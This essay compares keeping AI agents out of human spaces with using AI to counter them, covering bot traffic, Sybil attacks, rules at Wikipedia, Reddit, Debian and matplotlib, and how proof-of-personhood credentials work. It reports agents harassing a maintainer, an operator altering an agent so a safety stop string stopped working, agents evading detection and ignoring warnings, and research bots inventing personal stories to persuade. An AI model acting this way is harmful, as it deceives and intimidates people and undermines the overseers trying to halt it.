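# Segregation versus counter-AI: two defences against pervasive AI agents

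## What the two strategies are and what they guard against

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting, browsing or buying, with little or no human direction of each step. Agents now appear in places people built for one another, including comment sections, software projects, review sites, group chats and government consultations. People who want protection from agents have two broad strategies. Segregation keeps AI agents out of a space through a rule, a gate or a law, as when a forum admits only people and bans the bots it finds. Counter-AI uses AI to detect, filter, advise against or trap hostile or unwanted AI, or to repair the damage it does. An example is a mail program that reads incoming messages and throws away the machine-written scams.

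Ordinary users had little need for either defence while bots were easy to spot. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Renée DiResta describes the political bots of the mid-2010s as primitive and largely manageable; many just pasted the same text repeatedly. DiResta contrasts them with MJ Rathbun, an agent whose deployer stayed hidden. The agent offered a code improvement to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, turned it down, the agent looked up his website and other work and published an aggrieved blog post that called him weak, defensive and insecure.

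### What the traffic figures count

Automated traffic made up just over 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). Thales (2026), Imperva's parent company, divides this into bad bots (40% of all traffic) and harmless automation (13%). Both firms sell protection against bots, so the label "bad" deserves some caution.

Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for millions of websites, looked only at requests for HTML, the basic document behind a web page. On 2 December 2025, people made 47% of these requests and bots with no AI purpose made 44%. AI bots averaged 4.2% over the year, slightly less than Google's crawler alone. The bot share was lower across all web traffic, including images and other files, at around 30% according to Cloudflare data in FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025). By June 2026,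 Cloudflare's live tracker attributed 57.5% of requests to bots, according to Tyson's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026).

None of these numbers measures the share of fake people. A request is one fetch of one file, so a search crawler can make millions of requests without impersonating anyone, while a fake persona that posts twice a day makes very few. People's own use of AI also raises the bot share. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent may set off some 20 searches. Meta's estimate that about 4% of its monthly active users are false accounts and about 10% are duplicates, which Porcelli (2026) quotes beside the traffic figures in *Clear Human Web*, is a somewhat better guide. But Meta is estimating the fakes on its own service, and it is most likely to miss the most convincing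 ones.

### Four threats

The harms people want protection from are not all alike, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about another.

One party can pose as many people. Southern California's air-quality board received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed clean-heat rules before it voted 7–5 against them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*. The *Los Angeles Times* found that a consultant with industry ties had hired a software firm, CiviClick, to deliver comments in bulk. Clean-air advocates want an investigation into possible identity theft. CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in the campaign in an interview with Canary Media for *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. AI may have played no part in this case, but it makes such campaigns cheaper. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*,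 Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect that a single operator could run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and tone, all working towards one goal. This is still partly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African media, finds that the components are already emerging but finds no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

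Agents can also overwhelm people's attention without deceiving anyone, because an honestly labelled machine-written page takes as long to read as any other. According to a figure Porcelli cites, roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Someone looking for one traveller's account of a hotel has to sort through these sites to find it.

Persuasion can work even on people who know they are talking to an AI. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether the language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient. *Artificial Influence* (2023), which recounts the episode, concludes that labelling AI would solve only part of the problem. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* also warns that recognising AI-generated content may not protect people from its influence, but adds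 that conversational AI can reduce false beliefs as well as spread them.

The last threat is intrusion into computer systems. In a recent case DiResta describes, scammers asked Meta's AI chatbot for "assistance", and it added their email addresses to other people's accounts. The scammers then triggered password resets and took over the accounts. These attackers were humans exploiting a weakness in the AI, but automated attackers go after the same targets. According to Imperva, 27% of bot attacks in 2025 targeted APIs, the interfaces programs use to communicate directly with each other.

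Segregation is most useful against posing and flooding, which happen inside spaces that somebody runs and can close. It is less useful against a persuasive companion that a person has chosen to talk to in private. A humans-only policy is nearly useless against intrusion, because intruders ignore the rules. Passwords and access controls can restrict entry to computer systems, but much of the work of securing those systems is finding and fixing holes in the controls, and counter-AI has an obvious role there.

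### Rule, test and sanction

Any attempt to keep agents out needs a rule about who may enter, a test of whether a visitor qualifies, and a sanction for visitors that fail. DiResta saw all three in a group chat. One member had given an agent access to his WhatsApp account, and it replied in a thread on his behalf. Its phrasing was unlike his, and when asked, it admitted to being a bot. The moderator removed it and only then announced a humans-only policy. The test was a question, and it worked because the agent answered truthfully. An operator who wanted the agent to stay would presumably have told it to lie.

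Many exclusion rules lack one of the parts. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they do not want, and they bar AI crawlers from whole sites more often than any other kind. Cloudflare compares the file to a "keep out" sign because it does not control access. The company offers separate tools that track violations and let the owner block the offender, which in effect add the test and the sanction. California passed a law in 2018 that makes bot operators disclose their bots, but DiResta could find no reported case of enforcement. In the matplotlib affair, Shambaugh did apply the sanction by closing the request, but the hidden operator lost nothing and the quarrel moved to the open web.

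The test is the hard part. It can check identity, content or behaviour.

An identity test checks who or what is behind an account. Weak versions rely on a network address, a phone number or a particular device. A stronger version is the personhood credential, described in *Personhood credentials* (2024), a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without revealing who. Each issuer gives a person at most one. A content test examines the text or image itself for signs of machine authorship. A behaviour test examines how a visitor acts, such as its mouse movements, its posting rhythm or whether it acts in coordination with many other accounts. The CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, is a behaviour test that no longer works well. Porcelli notes that by 2010 a market sold human solutions for as little as one dollar per thousand puzzles. A program can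 now pass every challenge in reCAPTCHAv2, a widely used version, with no more attempts than a person needs.

Whether the two strategies are separate depends on which test a community uses to keep AI out. A human-only space is a site, community or institution whose rules admit people and bar AI agents, AI-made content or both. A detector judges from content or behaviour whether the source is an AI or a person. Most such detectors are themselves AI, so a human-only space that relies on one relies on counter-AI, and it fails if detectors stop working or wrongly flag too many people. A space that relies on credentials instead could keep working even if nobody could tell machine prose from human prose.

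However, Porcelli's own credential scheme limits how many identities a person can hold on a site but not what they post, so a verified person can still publish a page that a machine wrote. Credentials are enough for a community concerned only about fake members, but one concerned about AI-written text still needs a detector or has to trust its members.

People tend to combine the two strategies. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to constantly check for coordinated accounts, offer users "AI shields" that label or hide suspect posts, and, in limited cases, deploy openly labelled defensive agents. They also want stronger proof of identity, but they do not think it is enough on its own, because millions of people online lack identification and attackers can hijack verified accounts.

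### Why one party can be many

A credential needs an issuer, and many people would rather not depend on one. Computer security researchers have long asked whether a system without an issuer can prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many independent participants. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, showed that without a central authority such attacks are always possible under realistic conditions.

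Douceur was considering peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or do work for each other without a central server. These networks protect themselves by giving the same job to several machines, which doesn't work if those machines are really one machine using different names. A participant can use a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of others to establish that two strangers are distinct. Douceur examined the last two methods in networks that have no such agency.

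A participant can test newcomers itself by requiring each one to do something resource-intensive, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass it ρ times. If the weakest machine is a cheap phone, an attacker with a thousand times its computing power can appear as a thousand participants. All newcomers must also be tested at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can reuse the same resources for one identity after another, without limit. Storage is a partial exception, since a participant can keep checking that a newcomer still holds a large block of data, but this ties up most of the newcomer's disk.

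Vouching also fails to stop one attacker from acquiring many identities. Suppose a participant accepts any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. An attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can have them vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, even a single weak machine can acquire multiple identities by presenting a different one to each group of *q* participants in turn, since each group vouches for the one it saw. With 1,000 honest participants and a threshold of 10 vouchers, one machine ends up with 100 accepted identities.

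A network could close these gaps only if its participants had nearly identical resources, it tested them all at the same time, and it set its voucher threshold above the number of faulty participants. Douceur argued that no large system can meet these conditions. An ordinary website does not meet the timing condition, because it shows each visitor a puzzle on arrival.

Douceur's result does not show that a central authority will succeed. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each entity gets only one identity; in practice that takes a manual or in-person check, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. *Distributed Computing Column 43* describes later defences that work without a central authority by adding assumptions that the usual models leave out. One of these approaches uses the pattern of who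 knows whom.

Douceur's paper opens with an epigraph from Judith Donath, which says that people can supposedly have as many electronic personas as they have "time and energy to create". That seriously limited campaigns run by hand. Schroeder and colleagues recall that when Russia's Internet Research Agency operated on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Agents supply the time and energy for the price of computing. The weakness already existed in 2002, but agents have made it much cheaper to exploit against people, who expect a persona to be able to converse.

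### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute between segregation and counter-AI is partly about whether anyone can still detect AI and whether AI favours attack or defence. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to vary their slang and posting times well enough to evade older detectors, yet they make detection the first line of defence. They also doubt that well-meaning swarms could simply cancel out malicious ones, because honest operators cannot use impersonation and deceit.

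Delegation, in which a person authorises an AI agent to act for them within limits, creates a different problem because it blurs the line between human and AI that segregation has to draw. The agent in DiResta's group chat was speaking for a real member and was removed anyway. Porcelli's gate would let a program through if a person vouches for it and it stays within that person's quota.

Exclusion may not last even where it works today. DiResta considers it essentially impossible to secure human spaces against agents, and prefers shared spaces in which agents disclose themselves and answer to an identifiable owner. Commercial pressure also works against exclusion. According to Imperva, companies are already considering whether to admit agents to their services and what to charge them.

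## The case for keeping AI out, and the communities that have tried

Many communities have tried to keep AI out, often with no way to check whether a person or an AI is writing. Their members give several reasons, which lead to different rules.

### The reasons for exclusion

Some spaces exist so that people can do something together, and there even a good contribution from an AI defeats the purpose. Software projects often mark easy tasks as "good first issues" to give newcomers something to practise on. If an agent fixes one, the software gets slightly better and nobody learns anything. The Carpentries, which teaches coding and data skills to researchers, rejects AI solutions to these tasks for that reason under its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*. Steve Huffman, the chief executive of Reddit, makes a similar case for conversation. In remarks quoted by Social Media Today, he describes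 Reddit's product as human conversation, "messy, opinionated, sometimes great, sometimes not", and wants users to know when they are talking to a person. (Huffman also has advertisers to think about, and they pay to reach people.)

Better models don't weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on AI doing bad work. But it applies to fewer places than one might think. Barkeep49, an influential Wikipedia editor, says in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) that Wikipedians care that humans write their content. It is less clear that readers care. Someone who looks up the boiling point of mercury wants the right number and probably doesn't mind whether a human wrote it. Barkeep49 seems to recognise this difference, since he hopes Wikipedians can get readers to understand the advantages of an encyclopedia written by people.

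A more practical argument is that AI contributions take up too much of volunteers' time. An agent can write plausible code in minutes, but a project's maintainer may need far longer to judge whether it is any good. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked, describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post on his blog, The Shamblog. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and its volunteers were struggling to keep up with reviews. Wikipedia had the same problem. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed".

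The developers of Debian, a free operating system maintained by volunteers, debated this at length before a vote in August 2026. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) contains the eight proposals on the ballot. In one, Gard Spreemann objects that the person using the AI saves effort while other people do the extra checking. In another, Matthias Geiger raises a longer-term problem. Experienced developers put up with weak early work because today's newcomers will eventually replace them. A newcomer who relies on a model does not learn how Debian's packages work, so the time spent reviewing their work does not give the project a future reviewer.

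This argument could stop applying, unlike the argument from purpose. Volunteers would have less to complain about if agents' code became reliably good or if AI could do the reviewing. In his reply to Rathbun, Shambaugh conceded that the trade-offs would change as AI became more capable and that matplotlib's policies would adapt.

The remaining argument is about trust, and its best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay in *The Atlantic*, *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023). Dennett argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, which people can give only if they control their own attention. Counterfeit people, meaning AI systems that pass for human, can distract and confuse them and play on their fears. He expects the richest and most powerful companies and governments to run the most persuasive counterfeits, which would let them lead everyone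 else into accepting their own subjugation. He called these systems "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*) and wanted the law to treat them like forged money, with penalties both for making them and for passing them on.

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist, though he also finds it notable that Dennett was so scathing about an AI community full of his own fans. The comparison with money is also weak, because a central bank can publish the features of a real banknote, but nobody issues people. A suspected counterfeit person can't be checked against anything unless some institution starts issuing credentials.

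A smaller version of Dennett's worry came true in 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write comments there from multiple accounts over several months, to study how AI can influence opinions. According to Ho (2025), the moderators had to tell the forum's 3.8 million users about an "unauthorized experiment", and Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical". The AI made up personal stories, which were among the tactics the researchers had instructed it to choose from.

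The software developer Simon Willison (2025) likes to discuss things with strangers in good faith despite the risk of bots, and finds it abhorrent that a fake anecdote from a research bot might have shaped his opinion. He also doubts that the study fairly compared AI with humans, since it may only have shown that debaters do better when they can lie about their lives. The damage extends beyond the people who read those comments, because anyone who now posts a true story about an illness or a divorce on that forum has to expect some readers to wonder whether a machine wrote it.

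Dennett's argument condemns only AI that passes for human. A clearly labelled bot is not counterfeit, so someone persuaded by Dennett could settle for compulsory disclosure. Labels do much less for an exhausted volunteer, who still has to read the labelled patch. They don't help a project that sets aside easy tasks so that beginners can learn, because a labelled bot can still take those tasks.

### What the rules ban

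Actual rules differ in the same ways. Some ban AI accounts, some ban AI-written text no matter who posts it, and some ban only undisclosed AI.

| Community | What it bars | How it tests | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Article text that a language model wrote or rewrote, with two exceptions | Editors' judgement; writing style alone is not enough for sanctions | Editors delete the text and may block the account |
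| Reddit, site-wide | Automated accounts that break its rules; permitted ones carry a label | Account behaviour, such as posting speed, then a check for a human | Reddit restricts or removes the account |
| r/opensource, a Reddit forum | Projects that use AI, come from AI or serve AI | Moderators' discretion, plus minimum ages and contributor numbers | Moderators remove the post; asking for an exception brings a permanent ban |
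| matplotlib | New code without a human who understands it | The contributor has to demonstrate understanding | Maintainers close the request |
| Debian | No AI tool as such; contributors answer for their work | Ordinary review | Reviewers reject poor work on the usual grounds |
| LessWrong, a discussion forum | AI text that its author has barely edited | Moderators' judgement | Moderators reject the post |

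Most of these tests rely on a person's judgment. Only Reddit has a procedure for checking whether a human is behind an account, and it checks only a small minority of users.

### Wikipedia and TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia has let bots edit since 2002, provided that a human approves and supervises them. Language models created a different problem because people pasted in chatbot answers, often with invented references. Princeton researchers found signs of AI use in about 5% of 3,000 articles created in August 2024. Volunteers had formed a clean-up group in 2023, and in August 2025 editors agreed to let colleagues nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion. But the guideline in force at the start of March 2026 still only told editors not to generate new articles from scratch with a language model. It did not cover rewriting existing ones.

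An account called TomWikiAssist was active in the first week of that month. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes what followed in the most detail. The agent edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new articles. One was about Long Bets, a project for public wagers on the distant future, and was formatted well enough to pass a casual look. The volunteers who check every new article recognised the prose as AI-written and flagged it on 6 March. The agent soon confirmed that it was an AI, built on Anthropic's model Claude and running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. It also put a notice saying so on its user page, without being asked.

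An editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that the account was blocked for running unapproved bot scripts, so editors were applying the old rule about bots.

Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the bot had been for. (Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages.) The agent answered at length a day later and named its supposed operator. This created a new problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' real identities and it was unclear whom to hold responsible. An editor posted the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. The editor later searched the agent's public code and found evidence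 that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

The agent then posted a conduct complaint. It cited Wikipedia's civility rule because an editor had called it a "clanker", and the harassment rule because of the stop string. It also described questions about its operator as an attack on a private individual. Because the block prevented it from filing the complaint in the proper place, it asked an uninvolved editor to file it. Editors responded by revoking its talk page access as well.

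On 12 March the agent published its side on a blog. It accepted the block as fair, since it had not applied for approval, but objected to the stop string and the questioning. In another post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it insisted that it had chosen its own subjects. It also posted a warning about the stop string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

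There are reasons to doubt that all this shows an agent resenting its exclusion. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. He said he had sent it to Wikipedia because important material was missing, and he called the ban an overreaction. One Wikipedia editor thought that whether the agent had acted on its own made no practical difference, because editors would take the same action against a person pretending to be an agent.

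A less talkative account, HermeneuticMind, turned up on 19 March, making AI-written edits across a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic look like an ordinary household's by routing it through home internet connections. It stopped when editors confronted it, and they blocked it.

Editors adopted the current guideline the next day, 20 March, about two weeks after the first agent's block. The vote was lopsided, at 40 to 2 according to Quartz and 44 to 2 according to other reports. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do more damage than a human editor could, even one using a language model.

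Under the new version of *Writing articles with large language models*, editors may not use a language model to generate or rewrite article content. They may still accept a model's suggested refinements to their own prose if they check them and the model adds no content. They may also translate articles from other languages' Wikipedias under separate guidance. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but found it too lenient.

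Under the guideline, editors need more than stylistic signs before they punish anyone, because some people naturally write a bit like a language model. Editors are also expected to consider the person's recent edits and whether the text complies with Wikipedia's core content policies. This protects people from false accusations, but it also protects any agent whose citations check out. Inventing sources already broke the older rules, so the new guideline adds most when text is obviously machine-written but nobody has yet found an error in it. Editors can now remove such text without checking every sentence first.

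Wikipedia has since added detection software. Its edit filter, which compares edits with a set of conditions, has checked for possible AI text since December 2025 and for possible AI-sourced citations since September 2026. Another tool warns users who paste in text that still contains metadata from a major chatbot. These tools are probably good at stopping people who don't know the rule or didn't clean up their text. But an operator who rewrites an agent's code to get round a stop string can presumably also remove the metadata.

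### Reddit's labels and checks

Reddit bans much less than Wikipedia. Huffman set out its approach on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land (2026) reports that accounts using automation in permitted ways get an [App] label, while Reddit still removes spam and checks whether a human is behind selected accounts. Reddit also promised to make suspicious accounts easier to report. The labels began appearing on account profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

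Reddit checks that an account is run by a human when the account behaves suspiciously, for example by posting too fast. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, it told users that checks would be rare and that it was not introducing "sitewide human verification". It prefers passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device that the owner typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Third-party biometric services such as World ID are another option. Government identity documents are the last resort, though age-verification laws in Britain, Australia and some American states may require Reddit to use them.

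A passkey shows only that somebody did something with a device at one moment. It doesn't show that this person has just one account, or stop them from handing the account back to an agent five minutes later. Reddit accepts these limits so that it doesn't have to know who its users are, which matters a good deal on a site where people discuss things they would never put their names to.

Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day on average, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). The number is hard to interpret because it includes ordinary spam and doesn't measure how many bots Reddit missed. A rise could mean better enforcement or just more bots.

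As well as using labels and human checks, Reddit introduced AI filters in July and announced in October that it planned to require people to log in. Its defence therefore combines segregation, which uses the labels and checks to sort accounts, with counter-AI, which uses the filters against what the labels and checks miss.

All of this concerns accounts rather than the text they post, so a verified human can still post machine-written text on Reddit unless a forum's moderators forbid it. Huffman called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and said that the company was concentrating on whether a real person was behind each account. This position is coherent and answers Dennett's complaint fairly well, but it leaves the forums' volunteer moderators to deal with AI-written text themselves.

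### Open-source projects

r/opensource is Reddit's general forum for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 its moderators stopped accepting projects that use AI, were made with it or are meant for it. Projects must also be at least a year old and actively maintained, with a recognised open-source licence, an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The person posting needs a Reddit account at least a year old and a significant record of contributions. Registered nonprofits can skip these minimum requirements if they get approval first.

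The moderators permanently ban anyone who tries to post and then asks for an exception. This is harsh, but they estimated that they would otherwise receive 20 such messages a day.

Moderators use the minimum requirements as a substitute for detecting AI code. The moderator who announced the ban, Wolvereness, admitted that there was no "objective" way to implement it, and the rule leaves removals to moderators' discretion. A project that somebody generated with AI last weekend will usually have no history or community, which moderators can quickly see. But plenty of human projects also fall short of the minimums. One user had maintained a package for nine years without AI, and it had more than 300 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It no longer qualified because it had only one contributor. An old project with a large team could be full of undeclared AI code and still meet every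 minimum. Over a dozen commenters asked whether the ban now covered Linux, because they believed that its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it.

The r/opensource rules were hardest on people who don't write English. The announcement told them to "find a different community", because moderators cannot tell AI-written text from AI-translated text. Another moderator, ssddanbrown, learned of the changes only from notifications and publicly disagreed with the language rule and its wording. Wikipedia faced the same difficulty and made a regulated exception for translation. This creates more work for its editors, which r/opensource avoided for its moderators by turning away people who don't write English.

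matplotlib's rule is narrower. Its maintainers accept code written with AI as long as a human is involved who can show that they understand the changes. MJ Rathbun opened its request on 10 February 2026 under the account name crabby-rathbun, and its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh therefore had no detective work to do. He closed the request, explaining that the task was intended for human contributors, and the agent published its attack on him.

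The operator later came forward anonymously, and a follow-up on The Shamblog examines their story. They described the agent as a social experiment and had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. They gave it very little supervision. When it reported a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the blog post nor read it beforehand. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

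They also published the file that defined its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. His evidence for autonomy includes a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that came too quickly for a human to have researched them. That case is weakened because nobody could verify anything the operator said. These are one man's estimates about an attack on himself, but he sets out the evidence on each side. His practical point,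 that personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace, holds in all three cases.

matplotlib's rule did keep the code out, but the cost of enforcing it fell on an unpaid volunteer. If such attacks became common, maintainers might well think twice before turning an agent away.

Debian's developers considered a much broader ban and rejected it. Their voting system compares every option with every other, including "none of the above". Because Geiger's proposal would have written a ban on AI-assisted contributions into the project's Social Contract, it needed a three-to-one majority over "none of the above". It lost to that option by 257 to 144. Spreemann's softer proposal would have banned AI output but let contributors use AI for research and analysis. It beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost to the winning option by 251 to 139.

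The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors have to understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain responsible for it. Anyone planning large automated changes should discuss them first and have a human oversee the process. Disclosure is voluntary, and a maintainer reading a proposed change can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, as Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out.

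Enforcement came up repeatedly on the ballot. One of the permissive proposals called a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable". Geiger admitted that enforcement could be a challenge, but defended the ban as a statement of intent that he trusted the community to follow in good faith. This defence is plausible because Debian had 1,045 voting developers at the time, and a rule that most members of such a group follow voluntarily can work without any detector. But it would do nothing about strangers, who send much of what volunteers complain about.

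LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI, tried something in between. Its moderators published a policy in March 2025 that judges AI use by how much work the human has put in. Authors may use AI as a writing or research assistant if they add significant value and vouch for everything in the result, but they may not paste in a model's essay with little or no editing. As a rough guide, the moderators asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. Nobody can verify the time spent, but the guide shows honest authors how much care the forum expects. The moderators can judge the finished post by its quality, which spares them some arguments about where it came from.

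### Which agents get caught

Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent. TomWikiAssist wrote in a recognisable AI style and admitted everything when editors raised the matter. HermeneuticMind made some effort to hide its connection but kept posting recognisable AI text after warnings. The Zurich researchers' bots showed none of these signs, and r/changemyview's moderators learned of them only because the researchers notified them.

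That pattern may be misleading, because it is drawn only from agents that were caught. Wikipedia could have very few undetected agents or a great many, and the known cases would look the same. One editor was willing to bet that anyone in the Wikipedia discussion could build an agent that edited undetected. The Zurich experiment makes this easy to believe, at least for a forum where people expect to meet strangers and have no sources to check.

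Rules still help against agents that people can identify. Since March 2026, a Wikipedia editor who finds a competent AI rewrite of an existing article has been able to point to the guideline instead of having to argue about the rewrite's quality. Most people also obey rules they know about, and each person who decides not to paste in a chatbot's answer saves a volunteer some time.

Bans can discourage disclosure. TomWikiAssist and Rathbun were easier to exclude because they both disclosed that they were agents, so an operator who has read about them has an obvious reason to tell the next agent not to disclose it. Reddit's label at least gives the owner of a useful bot a reason to declare it, because a declared bot can stay. A strict human-only space cannot offer that, so it depends more heavily on a test that works when the visitor lies.

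## How proof of personhood works and what it can promise

Proof of personhood is evidence that a real person, ideally counted only once, is behind an account or request. It relies on an earlier, usually offline event, such as a visit to a passport office, because an account's operator may lie and controls what the account posts or admits. A site therefore never has to judge whether a comment sounds human.

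*Personhood credentials* sets two requirements for such a system. First, an issuer gives each person only one credential and takes steps against theft and transfer, such as making credentials expire. Second, nobody can use the credential to track its holder. The holder appears at each site under a pseudonym that works only there, and the sites and the issuer can't connect these pseudonyms even if they pool their records. The two requirements conflict, because easy ways to count people, such as photographing their passports, also identify them, so a system needs clever cryptography to meet both.

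### What AI has to be unable to do

The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline or get around state-of-the-art cryptography. Tobin South, one of the paper's co-authors, illustrates the first assumption in MIT News' *3 Questions* by saying that AIs "can't turn up at the DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. That is still true, though not everyone has to queue for a new credential, because an issuer can accept a passport, whose holder has already gone through the in-person steps. But an operator can get past the in-person check by paying a person to go in the AI's place.

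The assumption about cryptography needs more care than it did in 2024. Cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as the paper's example of factoring very large numbers. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, an old system that depends on factoring. Digg reported that one concerns factoring such keys in bulk. The Record reported soon afterwards that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. American officials urged a faster switch to newer systems, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

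South's remark that even the most sophisticated AIs "can't fake or break cryptography" is therefore now too strong. A safer assumption is that issuers can replace a weakened system before attackers exploit it. If they are too slow, the damage could be very large, because anyone who works out an issuer's secret signing key can make as many credentials as they like.

### From enrolment to the first visit

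Suppose Marta wants to join a forum that admits only people. She first enrolls with an issuer, which checks that she is real and that it hasn't given her a credential before. If she shows a passport, the issuer can mark the passport number as used without recording which credential she received.

Her phone then generates a pair of linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones, and the private key stays on her phone. Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, describes the whole system as a list of this kind. A human can put one key on it, nobody can put on two, and a bot can't put on any. (Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain whose users have long wanted a way to hold votes that rich people can't buy.)

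When Marta visits the forum, she has to show that one of the keys on the list is hers. If she showed which one, every site she visited would see the same key, and the sites could link her visits by comparing records. Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the forum that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is roughly "I hold the private key that matches some public key on this list".

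Such a proof could convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. She hides the balls behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks you whether she did. Someone who couldn't see the difference would have only about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers she is convinced, though she still doesn't know which ball is red.

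The forum also needs to check whether Marta has registered before. Her phone combines her secret with the forum's name to compute a number, which cryptographers call a nullifier. The same secret and forum name always give the same number, so if she tries to open a second account, the forum sees the same number and refuses. If the forum bans her, she can't come back under a new username. At another site her phone produces a different number, and nobody can work backwards from either number to her credential.

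If Marta loses her phone, an issuer that kept no link between her and her key can't tell which key to cancel. It could set short expiry dates, in which case she would wait a few weeks for a new credential, or it could keep some encrypted information about her, which would slightly reduce her privacy.

Some systems use blind signatures instead, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s for digital payments. The issuer signs a message without seeing it, much like signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. In a simplified version using RSA, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses the three so that raising a number to the power *e*, then to the power *d*, and taking the remainder after dividing by *n* gives back the original number.

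1. Marta's phone picks a random token *m* and a random disguise *r*, and sends the issuer *m*·*r*ᵉ.
2. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ·*r*, and sends it back.
3. The phone divides by *r*, leaving *m*ᵈ, which is the issuer's signature on *m*.
4. A site raises the signature to the power *e*. If it gets *m*, it knows that the issuer signed the token.

The issuer saw only *m*·*r*ᵉ. Any token could have produced that number with the right *r*, so the issuer can't recognise *m* when Marta spends it. Someone who later breaks RSA could forge new tokens, but still couldn't use the signatures to find out where Marta had been.

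### Four ways to establish that someone is one person

The cryptography only passes on the issuer's decision that Marta is a real person who has not enrolled before. The issuer can base that decision on evidence from her body, her government or her friends, or on her performance in a live test.

World, formerly called Worldcoin and co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses iris scans to tell people apart. In Buterin's description, a user enrols by staring into a device called the Orb while showing it a code that contains their public key. The Orb checks that the user is a real human and compares their iris with those of everyone already enrolled. Two scans of the same eye never match exactly, so it looks for a close match. If it finds none, it approves a short code computed from the scan, and the user has a World ID.

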